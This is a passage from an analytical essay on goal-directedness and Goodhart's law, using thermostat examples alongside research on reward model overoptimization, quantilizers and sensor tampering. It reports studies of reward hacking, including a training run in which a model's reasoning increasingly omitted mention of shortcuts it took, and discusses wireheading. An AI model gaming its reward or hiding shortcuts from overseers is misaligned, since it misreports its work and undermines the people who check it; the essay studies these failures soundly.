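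*Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) found Shah broadly correct but considered the issue more complex than Shah had suggested. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals. The post *there are no coherence theorems* disputes that the theorems behind the original argument exist.

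A natural reply to Shah is that a simple utility function is informative even if an arbitrary one isn't. Someone who knows the plant and the cost 3x² + u² can work out that the gain should be 3. The cost (u + 3x)² doesn't help, because one must already know the gain to write it down. Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a definition in 2018. They call a system an agent if "it pursues this objective" is a shorter description of its behaviour than a list of what it does.

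The two costs also imply different gains when the plant changes. Suppose the deviation starts to grow twice as fast, so that x′ = 2x + u. The best gain for 3x² + u² is now about 4.6, whereas for (u + 3x)² it is still 3. An ordinary proportional controller keeps its gain of 3. An engineer who cared about error and effort would replace it. The cost 3x² + u² therefore describes the engineer's goal, and it describes the controller only while the plant stays the same.

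Shah's objection leaves room for other reasons to expect goals. AI Impacts argues that coherence still pushes systems toward goal-directed behaviour. The gain of 1.5 is a small example, since anybody who dislikes both error and effort has a reason to raise it. Defenders of the original argument add that training usually scores outcomes, so it would remove a policy that spends resources only to end up where it started. This is a better argument than coherence alone, but it assumes that something in training already favours certain outcomes. If it works, it applies to a trained controller as well as to a trained search.

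### Disturbing a quantity

William T. Powers, who brought control theory into psychology, complained in 1978 that the existing arguments about inner purposes, including those of Rosenblueth and colleagues, were all qualitative and had failed to settle the issue. In his own experimental method, an observer guesses which quantity a system controls, calculates how far a gentle disturbance would move it if nothing pushed back, and then applies the disturbance. If the quantity moves much less than calculated because the system's actions cancel the disturbance, the guess was probably right. The system's goal is the level at which it holds that quantity.

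A portable radiator that adds 1 degree per step would warm the heated room from 20 degrees to 30 if the main heater stayed at 2. A controller with integral action cuts its heating from 2 to 1 and brings the room back to 20, so the room's temperature looks like the controlled quantity. The proportional controller with a gain of 0.4 lets the room warm from 16 degrees to 18, which is still far less than the 10-degree rise with no response.

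If a candle next to the thermometer makes it read 3 degrees too high, the integral controller brings the reading back to 20, and the room cools to 17. So the first guess wasn't quite right, because the thermostat controls the reading rather than the room's temperature. The designer wanted a warm room and, on learning of the problem, would move the candle or the thermometer. By this test, the thermostat and its designer have different goals, and we can tell without looking for an objective inside either of them. This difference is misalignment on a small scale, and it involves no search by the thermostat.

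The test shares a weakness with measuring optimization in bits, because both require the observer to decide what would have happened otherwise. If we push a marble in a bowl and forget to allow for the slope, it moves less than we predicted and seems to be controlling its position. The observer also has to think of the right quantity, and without the candle we would have gone on believing that the thermostat controlled the room's temperature.

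### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a more demanding test, under which a system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions do. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese in the right square 90 percent of the time and in the left square otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose only 75 percent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and going left 30 percent. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It would also switch sides if the ice usually carried it in the opposite direction.

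Kenton and colleagues turn this into an algorithm that uses the results of such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. The experimenter must change a rule of the environment and let the system find out, because moving the cheese once, after the mouse has chosen, would reveal nothing about the mouse's reasons. The test excludes a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because the rock would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Such a rock is a problem for definitions based on fit or compression, since it is perfect for stopping the water, though only by accident.

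Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat by itself as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would respond to the falling temperature by turning the cooler up, and with 0 degrees outside, the room would head toward −30. A designer who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so they do count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. They treat most policies from reinforcement learning similarly: the training process is an agent, while the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. In their view, simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Other definitions leave that process out. The one in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), for instance, requires only that an observer can consistently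 interpret a machine, as it stands, as solving a decision problem.

This test doesn't separate search from feedback. The search program that runs the heater fails unless something updates its model, which still describes a heater. An extremum-seeking controller passes without a model or a list of plans, because it makes small trial changes that would show that the effect of its actions had reversed.

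A system that fails the test can still cause harm, for example by leaving a room at −30. A controller that has a goal only in Powers's weaker sense can hold the wrong quantity steady and resist people who try to move that quantity by ordinary disturbances. An argument that assumes the system will find new means when the old ones stop working requires either the stronger sense of "goal" used by Kenton and colleagues or a training process that keeps running.

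### Doubts about measuring goals

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their targets is a behavioural measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. It scores a system by how well we can predict its actions by assuming that it optimizes a given utility function. Rajcic and Søgaard object that if a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good, so a mouse looking for cheese behaves like one wandering about. They concede that the measure may already handle this case, since it gives a score of zero for any goal a system can't affect.

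Their objection about precision is harder to answer, because each goal has more specific versions that fit the same behaviour. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might want to win or to win by a certain margin. Disturbances can separate some of these goals, as the candle separated the reading from the room, but an experiment can only separate the possibilities that somebody thought to test. A second mouse adds to the problem, because each mouse's best move then depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

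Researchers who take a mechanistic approach look for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard object that different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, and that part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and trained classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance.

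That experiment is narrow. Two kinds of classifier couldn't identify a task from the raw weights of very simple networks, and the experiment didn't involve changing anything inside a network. But the heated room supports part of the criticism, because nobody could tell from the formula 8 − 0.4T whether the controller was aiming at 20 degrees or 16. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put AI agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, without first deciding what the agents' goals are. They accept that existing measures may still be useful if researchers state their assumptions.

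*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) is more optimistic. It places simple dynamical systems, organisms and AI models on one continuum, and proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that merely appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilize information about a goal. This is easy with a thermostat, because researchers can turn the dial and see whether the temperature it holds changes. In a trained network, they would first have to find the part that sets the goal, if there is one.

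## Proxy overoptimization when candidates are ranked

In proxy overoptimization, the goal that causes the trouble is written down explicitly as a score. The argument was first made about selection processes, such as a program that generates many answers to a question and shows the user the one with the highest rating. Its three premises are that there are several candidates, that the score differs from what people want, and that the process picks the candidate with the highest score. Together they imply that the winner will usually be worse than its score suggests. Under further conditions, a long search can produce something no better than a candidate picked at random.

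### The winner's luck

Suppose each candidate's score is its true value plus an error, where the value and the error are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate picked at random has an expected score and an expected value of 0, so the scores aren't biased.

The best of ten candidates has an expected score of 2.18. Value and error have equal variance, so on average each contributes half of that, and the winner's expected value is 1.09. The best of 1,000 has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected value of 2.29. The score now overstates the value by an average of 2.29, up from 1.09, although the scoring is no worse. In general, value's expected share of the winning score is the variance of the values divided by the sum of the two variances. If the errors had a variance of 3, the best of 1,000 would have an expected score of 6.48 but an expected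 value of only 1.62.

This is a reason to distrust the winner's score, but not to stop searching, since the winner's expected value still rises with every extra candidate. The result changes if very large errors are possible. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand triggers a fault in the scoring, which adds between 100 and 10,000 points regardless of value. A candidate with the fault beats every candidate without it, and between two that have it, the one with more added points usually wins. So if any candidate has the fault, the winner's expected value is about 0.

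| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's value, normal errors | Winner's value with rare faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

The fault hardly ever appears with ten candidates but almost always does with 10,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for a process that picks at random among all candidates above some threshold score. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme results falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of value and its tail is heavy enough relative to the tail of value, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected value back down to that of an ordinary candidate. This happens because a very high score nearly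 always comes from a very large error, so it reveals almost nothing about value. If the error has a very light tail and value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without bound as the threshold rises.

That second result also requires the errors to be independent of value. In a case adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a judge scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but its errors on candidates with values between −1 and 1 are normally distributed with a variance of 4. Nearly all the candidates that score above a high threshold are mediocre ones with lucky errors. The average value of the candidates above the threshold stays below 1 however high the threshold is, even though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of value.

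### Four types of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, imagine a regulator who can't observe the goal directly and so allows only states of the world where some metric reaches a threshold. They distinguish four ways this can go wrong.

Selecting the candidate with the highest score on a metric also selects for the difference between the metric and the goal, so the winner's high score is partly luck. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, occurs with any inexact metric.

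In the extremal type, selection leads to unusual cases where the relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. The regulator may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from language models. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a model that learns to rate answers may keep rewarding length well after the extra length has stopped helping.

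In the causal type, someone raises the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who changes the grades, for example, raises the metric without teaching anything. Similarly, if length is the metric and informative answers tend to be both longer and better, choosing the longest of several answers will tend to find an informative one, but padding a poor answer won't improve it. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal types need only selection, while the causal type needs an intervention. The causal type is therefore an obvious danger for controllers, which intervene at every step.

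The adversarial type involves a second agent with its own goals. The standard story, possibly a legend, is that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, and people began to breed them. A second agent can also act before the regulator chooses, by making sure that the candidates that score well serve its own purposes, and this can happen even if the regulator only sorts a list.

### Running into a limit

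The extremal type can occur without a list of candidates if some other process pushes the proxy just as far. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth examines a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy ignores some of the features that matter. In one example, true value is x + y, where x could be happiness and y beauty, but the proxy measures only x. Neither x nor y can be negative, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ at or below 20.

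Suppose the world starts at x = 3 and y = 3, with a true value of 6. At first there are spare resources, so x can rise to about 3.6 without reducing y, and true value rises to 6.6. After that, every increase in x requires a cut in y. The proxy reaches its maximum at x = 4.25 and y = 0, where true value has fallen to 4.25. A program that ranked all the possible states would end up there, and so would one that kept increasing x wherever it could. The theorem behind the model applies to any process that converges to a state where the proxy is as high as possible, whatever route it takes. It shows that every feature the proxy ignores ends up at its minimum.

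That isn't always a loss. If the same process starts at x = 2 and y = 2, it raises true value from 4 to 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that harm follows from a further condition on costs and values, but Neth objects that their result guarantees harm only if the ignored features can fall far enough. The condition also excludes any measure of value with a lower limit, although proxies can fail in those cases too.

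*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) attributes a similar geometric explanation for reinforcement learning to Karwowski and colleagues (2024). They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat faces, and training for a proxy reward moves the policy through it. While the policy is inside the shape, training on a proxy that roughly agrees with the true reward raises both. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and the direction that raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

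In 2022, Skalse and colleagues defined a proxy reward as hackable, relative to a set of policies, if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. Aouad and colleagues describe the opposite property, unhackability, as very restrictive because, apart from trivial cases, the two rewards must rank the policies in the same order.

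The definition of hackability applies to plain feedback controllers. Suppose the plant x′ = x + u is under proportional control, the true cost is the total squared error plus the total squared effort, and the proxy is the squared error alone. Raising the gain from 1.5 to 2 cuts the error from 1 to 0.5 and the true cost from 3.25 to 2.5, so the proxy is unhackable if only those two gains are available. Raising the gain from 3 to 4 cuts the error from 0.25 to 0.17 but increases the true cost from 2.5 to 2.83, so the proxy is hackable if those two gains are available. Neither controller compares options while it runs, so the harmful change from 3 to 4 happens only if something else, such as an engineer or a training program, chooses between the gains.

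### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

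They used each proxy both to pick the best of n answers, which is called best-of-n sampling, and to train the language model by reinforcement learning. To compare the two methods, the researchers measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original one by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

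best-of-n: d (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d (α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise and then fall. The researchers chose the first formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

With best-of-n, it is hard to get far past the peak. If α were 1 and β 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at about 1,400 answers and fall back to its starting value only at about 200 billion. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so a long run can go much further. Reinforcement learning also needed more divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of divergence, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require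 the finished system to choose among answers, though it did require a training process that rated them.

Larger proxies and more comparisons improved gold scores. A larger language model didn't overoptimize more than a smaller one. Penalizing divergence affected the gold score the same way as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in gold score mainly to extremal failure and thought their models were too weak for adversarial failure.

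Kwa and colleagues later proved that the penalty on divergence can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then behave almost exactly like the original but, very rarely, produce an answer with an enormous score. This can raise its average score arbitrarily high while the divergence stays near zero and its usefulness doesn't improve. They tested two open reward models and found mostly light-tailed scores. Light-tailed errors that are independent of answer quality shouldn't make true value fall, so they suspect that the errors in the earlier experiments depended on quality.

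Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. They used GPT-4 as the judge, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results too. So overoptimization can occur even when the score doesn't come from a separate component.

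Aouad and colleagues asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows with the square root of either the divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. They tested the prediction about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the best gold scores. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40 percent. They conclude that optimizing a reward resembles choosing among normally distributed draws using noisy comparisons, which is nearly the same calculation as for the winner's luck. The same curve appeared when they replaced best-of-n with idealized reinforcement learning, which they simulated by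 reweighting sampled answers rather than training policies.

None of these experiments ended in disaster, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent would cause one. Their agent knows its environment and follows the policy that maximizes a fixed proxy reward, which depends only on outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it is worse, by a set margin, than what a policy with no information would achieve. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot maximizing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, the designer could avoid catastrophe only by supplying more information about what people want than is practical. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still yields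 something valuable, as stopping at 100 candidates does in the example with faults.

The proof assumes that the agent reaches the maximum but doesn't say how it finds its policy, so it doesn't require internal search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three reasons why real training falls short of the maximum: the network can't represent every function, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops before finding the best settings. The paper regards these shortfalls as additional sources of misalignment because they make the system's behaviour differ from the stated objective in ways nobody chose. But the same shortfalls mean that a theorem about exact maximizers doesn't directly apply to trained networks.

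### Plans that an evaluator would rate highly

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that many of these failures come from designing an agent to search for plans that some evaluator would rate highly. The evaluator could be a model of a human judge or a part of the agent itself. Any realistic evaluator overrates some plans, and a wide search for high ratings tends to find them. A more capable agent would find more of them, so the evaluator would have to withstand stronger adversarial pressure as the agent improves.

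Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. The first cares about working hard, while the second cares about finding plans that a model of the mother would rate as hard work. If a strange plan could fool that model, the second child has a reason to look for it, but the first doesn't, because a plan to fool the mother involves no hard work. Turner concluded that an agent with decent values doesn't need an evaluator that is right about every conceivable plan, since it never looks for the plan with the highest rating. On this view, the first two premises are harmless enough in ordinary life, and the danger comes from the third, choosing the top-scoring plan, when the candidates include every plan the agent can imagine.

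The obvious reply is that something still has to give the first child those values. In machine learning, training does this. Maier and colleagues describe training in general terms as a search through a set of functions for one that scores well on an objective. If the objective overrates some behaviour, training can reinforce that behaviour even if the agent never thinks about ratings. The reinforcement learning experiments show that this can happen, since the gold score fell even though the finished model wasn't ranking its own answers.

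Turner's argument keeps some of its force, because training can reinforce only what the agent actually does. A plan that would fool the evaluator but that the agent never tries has no effect on training, whereas an agent that searches for high ratings could find the plan in its imagination and then carry it out. The two processes therefore draw on different sets of candidates. (Training isn't the only outer process that can do this, since a deployed language-model agent can also drift toward a proxy through feedback on its own earlier outputs.)

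In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave an example of selection by training, with figures quoted here from *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning, Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to reward hacking (shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended) became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

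If the 26 percent increase is a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the omissions. Training improved the wording of the reasoning, which was a proxy for honest work, without improving the work itself. The figures don't show whether the model planned to hide anything, since ordinary reinforcement could have produced them by making certain words less likely.

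### Choosing at random from the top

If the problem comes from choosing the top-scoring candidate, one remedy is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, proposed in 2016. It starts from a base distribution of candidates, such as the actions a person might take, and picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by score. With q at 1 percent and 1,000 candidates, it picks one of the ten with the highest scores.

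In the example with normal errors, quantilizing reduces the expected value from 2.29 to about 1.9. With the rare faults, it makes a large difference. One candidate in a thousand has the fault, so on average one of the ten top candidates has it, and the quantilizer picks a faulty candidate 10 percent of the time. Its expected value is about 1.7 and stays there with 10,000 candidates, whereas always taking the highest score then gives roughly 0.

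A quantilizer limits overoptimization by making any kind of candidate at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. When q is 1 percent, a plan that a person would choose once in a million times has at most a one-in-10,000 chance of being chosen. The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are dangerous, but it is useful only if dangerous plans are rare in the base distribution. A smaller q gives higher scores and less protection, and for heavy-tailed errors the theorem of Kwa and colleagues implies that the gain in value eventually disappears as q shrinks. The bound also weakens over long tasks if a program quantilizes each action separately, because the factor of 1/q applies again at every step. With q at 1 percent, a dangerous pair of actions could become 10,000 times as likely.

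Quantilizing means picking at random from the best-ranked candidates, so it requires several candidates. The search program that runs the heated room could do this. When the room is at 19 degrees and the outside is at 0, the best tenth of the program's heating levels runs from 2.7 to 3, so picking one of these at random would leave the room within 0.2 degrees of its target. The formula that replaces the program gives only one heating level for each pair of temperatures, so it can't quantilize. The engineer who tunes a thermostat in simulation has several gains to choose from, and could pick one at random from the best tenth before installing it.

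## How proxies fail in a feedback loop

A thermostat also has a proxy, its thermometer reading, but it doesn't choose among candidates, so it can't pick the one whose score is most inflated by error. In 2019, David Manheim and Abram Demski debated whether Goodhart's law applies to such a system at all.

A pure controller cannot sample a state of the world without entering it, and often cannot go back. From this, Manheim concluded that two kinds of failure are especially harmful in selection and may matter less in control. These are regressional failures, where the chosen option scored well partly by luck, and extremal failures, where the metric breaks down in unusual conditions. Causal failures, where an intervention on the metric bypasses or damages the goal, matter more in control. In Manheim's rocket example, a program that searches for fuel-efficient routes might pick one that swings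 around the sun and kills the astronauts with heat. The guidance system only follows a route that the designers have already fixed. But if its own actions change the conditions it works in, it cannot start again, and it may go on steering by a model that no longer applies.

Demski's first reply went further, tentatively suggesting that Goodhart's law applies only to selection, except perhaps for the causal type. A selection process explicitly optimizes a score, which an observer can compare with what its makers wanted. A controller just steers, and observers attribute any goal to it, so Demski could not see where to find a proxy. If the controller's code contained a utility function that conflicted with its builders' purpose, Demski would call that misspecification. Demski doubted that a controller would need such a function unless it planned internally, which would involve selection. Even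 the causal type looked to Demski like an error in a planning controller's model. Reinforcement learning was different because the system clearly responds to one particular signal. The failure Demski had in mind there was wireheading, in which an agent gets reward by interfering with the signal instead of doing the task.

Manheim agreed that overoptimization differs between search processes and controllers, and that in a controller any gap between intention and outcome is an alignment problem. He still thought the connections between the two were worth keeping. Demski then softened the claim that the four types do not apply to controllers, saying only that applying them is more complicated. Both said they held their views weakly. Neither worked through a numerical example of a controller, which is easy to do with the heated room.

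### A thermometer that reads two degrees low

If the room's thermometer always reads 2 degrees too low, the controller with integral action brings the reading to 20 and the room settles at 22. The room then stays 2 degrees too warm however long the controller runs, because the controller passes on the sensor's error without enlarging it. In a selection process, the gap between the winner's score and its value tends to widen as the number of candidates grows.

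This example also answers Demski's question about where the proxy is. The thermostat controls the thermometer reading, which is a proxy for the room temperature the occupants care about. An observer can compare the two, as in the case of the candle next to the thermometer, without having to find a utility function in the thermostat.

Random errors do even less harm on average. A search that keeps the highest score also keeps the error that helped produce it, but a controller responds to every reading, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. They still make the room's temperature fluctuate. If each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 degrees, proportional control with a gain of 0.4 makes the temperature vary with a standard deviation of about 0.02 degrees. With a gain of 1.8, the standard deviation is about 0.2 degrees.

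In a simple controller, the closest equivalent to stronger optimization is a higher gain. Suppose the heating is proportional, u = K × (20 − reading), where K is the gain, and it is 0 degrees outside. The room settles at 20K/(K + 0.1) degrees if the thermometer is accurate and at 22K/(K + 0.1) if it reads 2 degrees low. Each step multiplies any remaining deviation from the settling temperature by 0.9 − K.

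| Gain K | Room, accurate thermometer | Room, thermometer 2 degrees low | Deviation after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16.0 | 17.6 | half as large |
| 1 | 18.2 | 20.0 | a tenth as large, opposite sign |
| 1.5 | 18.8 | 20.6 | 60 percent as large, opposite sign |
| 1.8 | 18.9 | 20.8 | 90 percent as large, opposite sign |
| 2 | never settles | never settles | 10 percent larger, opposite sign |

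With the faulty thermometer, a gain of 1 happens to give exactly the right temperature, because the sensor's error cancels the usual shortfall of proportional control. Raising the gain toward 1 brings the room closer to the target, and raising it past 1 makes the room too warm. So a controller can also overoptimize a proxy, in that the result first improves and then worsens. But the harm is limited, because the formula never gives a temperature above 22 degrees, however large the gain K is.

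The loop becomes unstable before the room gets that warm. Above a gain of 1.9, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was meant to remove. This also happens with a perfect thermometer, so it is a failure of control rather than of the proxy. Delays make it worse. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) considers a simple integral controller whose action takes time to affect the quantity it controls. The controller is stable only if its gain is below about one divided by the delay.

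For these sensor errors, Manheim was right that regressional Goodhart matters less in control, because a more aggressive thermostat does not select for larger errors in its thermometer.

### How control hides cause and effect

Causal failures do not depend on extremes. Manheim's earlier post in the same series, *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects*, gives the example of someone filling a cup who tries to get the water level near the top. Overfilling the cup would be an extremal failure. Moving it next to a wall to catch more water and breaking it against the wall would be a causal failure, and this takes very little optimization.

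The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975 as a warning about control, in a discussion of monetary policy. In the version that Goodhart (2006) repeats, a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control something. A thermostat can cause such a collapse. The heated room settles at the outside temperature plus ten times the heating level. The table shows what someone would record in different weather, first with integral action and then with proportional control at a gain of 0.4.

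| Outside | Heating, integral | Room, integral | Heating, proportional | Room, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 20 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 20 | 1.2 | 17 |
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.8 | 18 |

Under integral control, the heating halves as the weather warms, and the room stays at 20 degrees. An analyst who knew nothing about heaters might conclude that neither heating nor weather affects the room. The proportional controller's records are even more misleading, because the room is coldest when the heating is highest. If the landlord believed either analysis and turned off the heating to save money, the room would fall to 0 degrees on a freezing day.

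Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat. In *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), Milton Friedman compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good one. The US Federal Reserve had learned to adjust the money supply to offset changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. The money supply grew by 3.2 percent a year while velocity rose, from 1988 to 1997, and the Fed let it grow by 7.5 percent a year when velocity fell. Inflation stayed fairly low throughout, so those years alone might suggest that money growth hardly matters for prices, which is the opposite of what Friedman believed. Friedman didn't discuss correlations in the article, and other economists drew the statistical lesson.

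Kennaway measured the effect in a simulated integral controller that faced a slowly varying random disturbance for 1,000 seconds. The controller reduced the variation of the controlled quantity to about a twenty-third of the disturbance's. It sensed the controlled quantity but not the disturbance, yet its output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled quantity and −0.999 with the disturbance. The correlations therefore did not reveal the direct causal links, and the strongest one was between two variables with no direct link. In this simulation the controlled quantity is exactly the sum of the output and the disturbance. But when an observer could measure only part of the disturbance, accounting for nine tenths of its variance, the sum of that part and the output had a correlation of just 0.13 with the controlled quantity.

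Real controllers are often less exact. The Watt governor, the textbook example of feedback, regulates a steam engine's speed with a pair of spinning balls. Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, points out that the speed still depends weakly on the workload, though many accounts describe it as constant. The paper attributes this dependence to the type of feedback loop, which cannot hold a precise set point. The room's proportional controller has the same limitation.

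Errors in control can also help an analyst estimate how a system behaves. *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) describes a house whose owner sets the heating each morning according to the temperature outside, with some random errors. Given enough data, a regression that includes both the outside temperature and the heating recovers their true effects on the house. Without the owner's errors, the two would be perfectly correlated and no regression could separate their effects. A better controller therefore leaves less evidence of how the system works, unless someone deliberately varies the controller's output.

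Records of a plant that is already under control can mislead anyone who uses them to choose a proxy or train a system. A program that learned to predict a room's temperature from the records of a nearly perfect thermostat might learn that heating has no effect, and a planner that relied on those predictions would have no reason to heat. The thermostat itself works correctly, and the damage comes when a person or a program changes it based on correlations that existed only because it was working.

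### A false reading steers the plant

The thermometer that read 2 degrees low did limited damage because its reading still rose and fell with the temperature. If the thermometer instead can't show more than 19 degrees, the measured error never falls below one degree, so the integral controller raises the heating to the maximum. With 0 degrees outside, the room ends up at 30. This is an extremal failure because the thermometer is accurate only up to 19 degrees and the controller heats the room past that. Whether extremal failures matter less for control, as Manheim suggests, therefore depends on the sensor. A set point limits the harm only if the reading can reach it before the plant reaches a dangerous state.

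The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had a related cause. Flight software called MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. In its final report a year later, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that a repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor. The contributing factors it listed included MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction.

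Pushing the nose down normally lowers the angle of attack, so with an accurate sensor the reading would soon have fallen below the level that triggered MCAS. Because the sensor read 21 degrees too high, the reading stayed above that level. The pilots repeatedly trimmed the nose back up, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switch. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading from one sensor also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

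MCAS was simpler than the room's controller in one respect, because it moved the tail by a preset amount each time instead of holding the angle at a set point. It didn't compare plans or model the pilots, and it treated their corrections like any other influence on the aircraft. The accidents show that a feedback system can persistently work against the people trying to correct it even if it does no search. In 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved changes to the feedback loop. The new software compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they disagree by too much. It activates only once for each high reading, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots can't counteract it by pulling back on the control column.

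### When a controller tampers with its sensor

The MCAS accidents were not wireheading, because MCAS did not corrupt its own sensor. A controller tampers with a sensor only if its own actions change the reading by a route that bypasses the thing being measured. Simple controllers can do this too. Suppose someone connects the room's controller to a small lamp placed so that it warms only the thermometer. The controller multiplies its running total of past errors by 0.05 to set the heater, as before, and by 0.5 to set how many degrees the lamp adds to the reading.

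With 0 degrees outside, the running total settles at 20. The heater then adds 1 degree per step, which keeps the room at 10 degrees, and the lamp adds another 10 degrees to the reading. The thermometer shows 20, so the controller has no error left to correct, even though the room is too cold for the occupants. The wiring determined how much the heater and the lamp each contribute to the reading, without the controller discovering the lamp or selecting it over the heater. That division stays the same as long as the two gains do.

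Whether this counts as wireheading depends on the definition. In the exchange with Manheim, Demski suggested that the word makes sense only when the system has partial access to the true value and severs that connection. In the room with the lamp, the connection is weaker but still there. If somebody opens a window, the reading falls and the heater comes on more strongly, though the lamp again helps bring the reading back up.

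The connection would no longer hold if something could change the gains. Suppose a reinforcement learning program adjusts them and is rewarded for readings close to 20, with a small penalty for energy use. If the lamp uses less electricity than the heater, every shift from heater to lamp raises the reward, so training would tend to keep shifting towards the lamp until the heater was off. A planner whose model included the lamp could reach the same result at once, without having tried it. So a fixed controller can tamper with its sensor, but the tampering grows only if something selects settings or plans that score well. In reinforcement learning, that selection happens during training, and the resulting policy can then rely on the lamp without comparing it with other options.

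### Climbing without a set point

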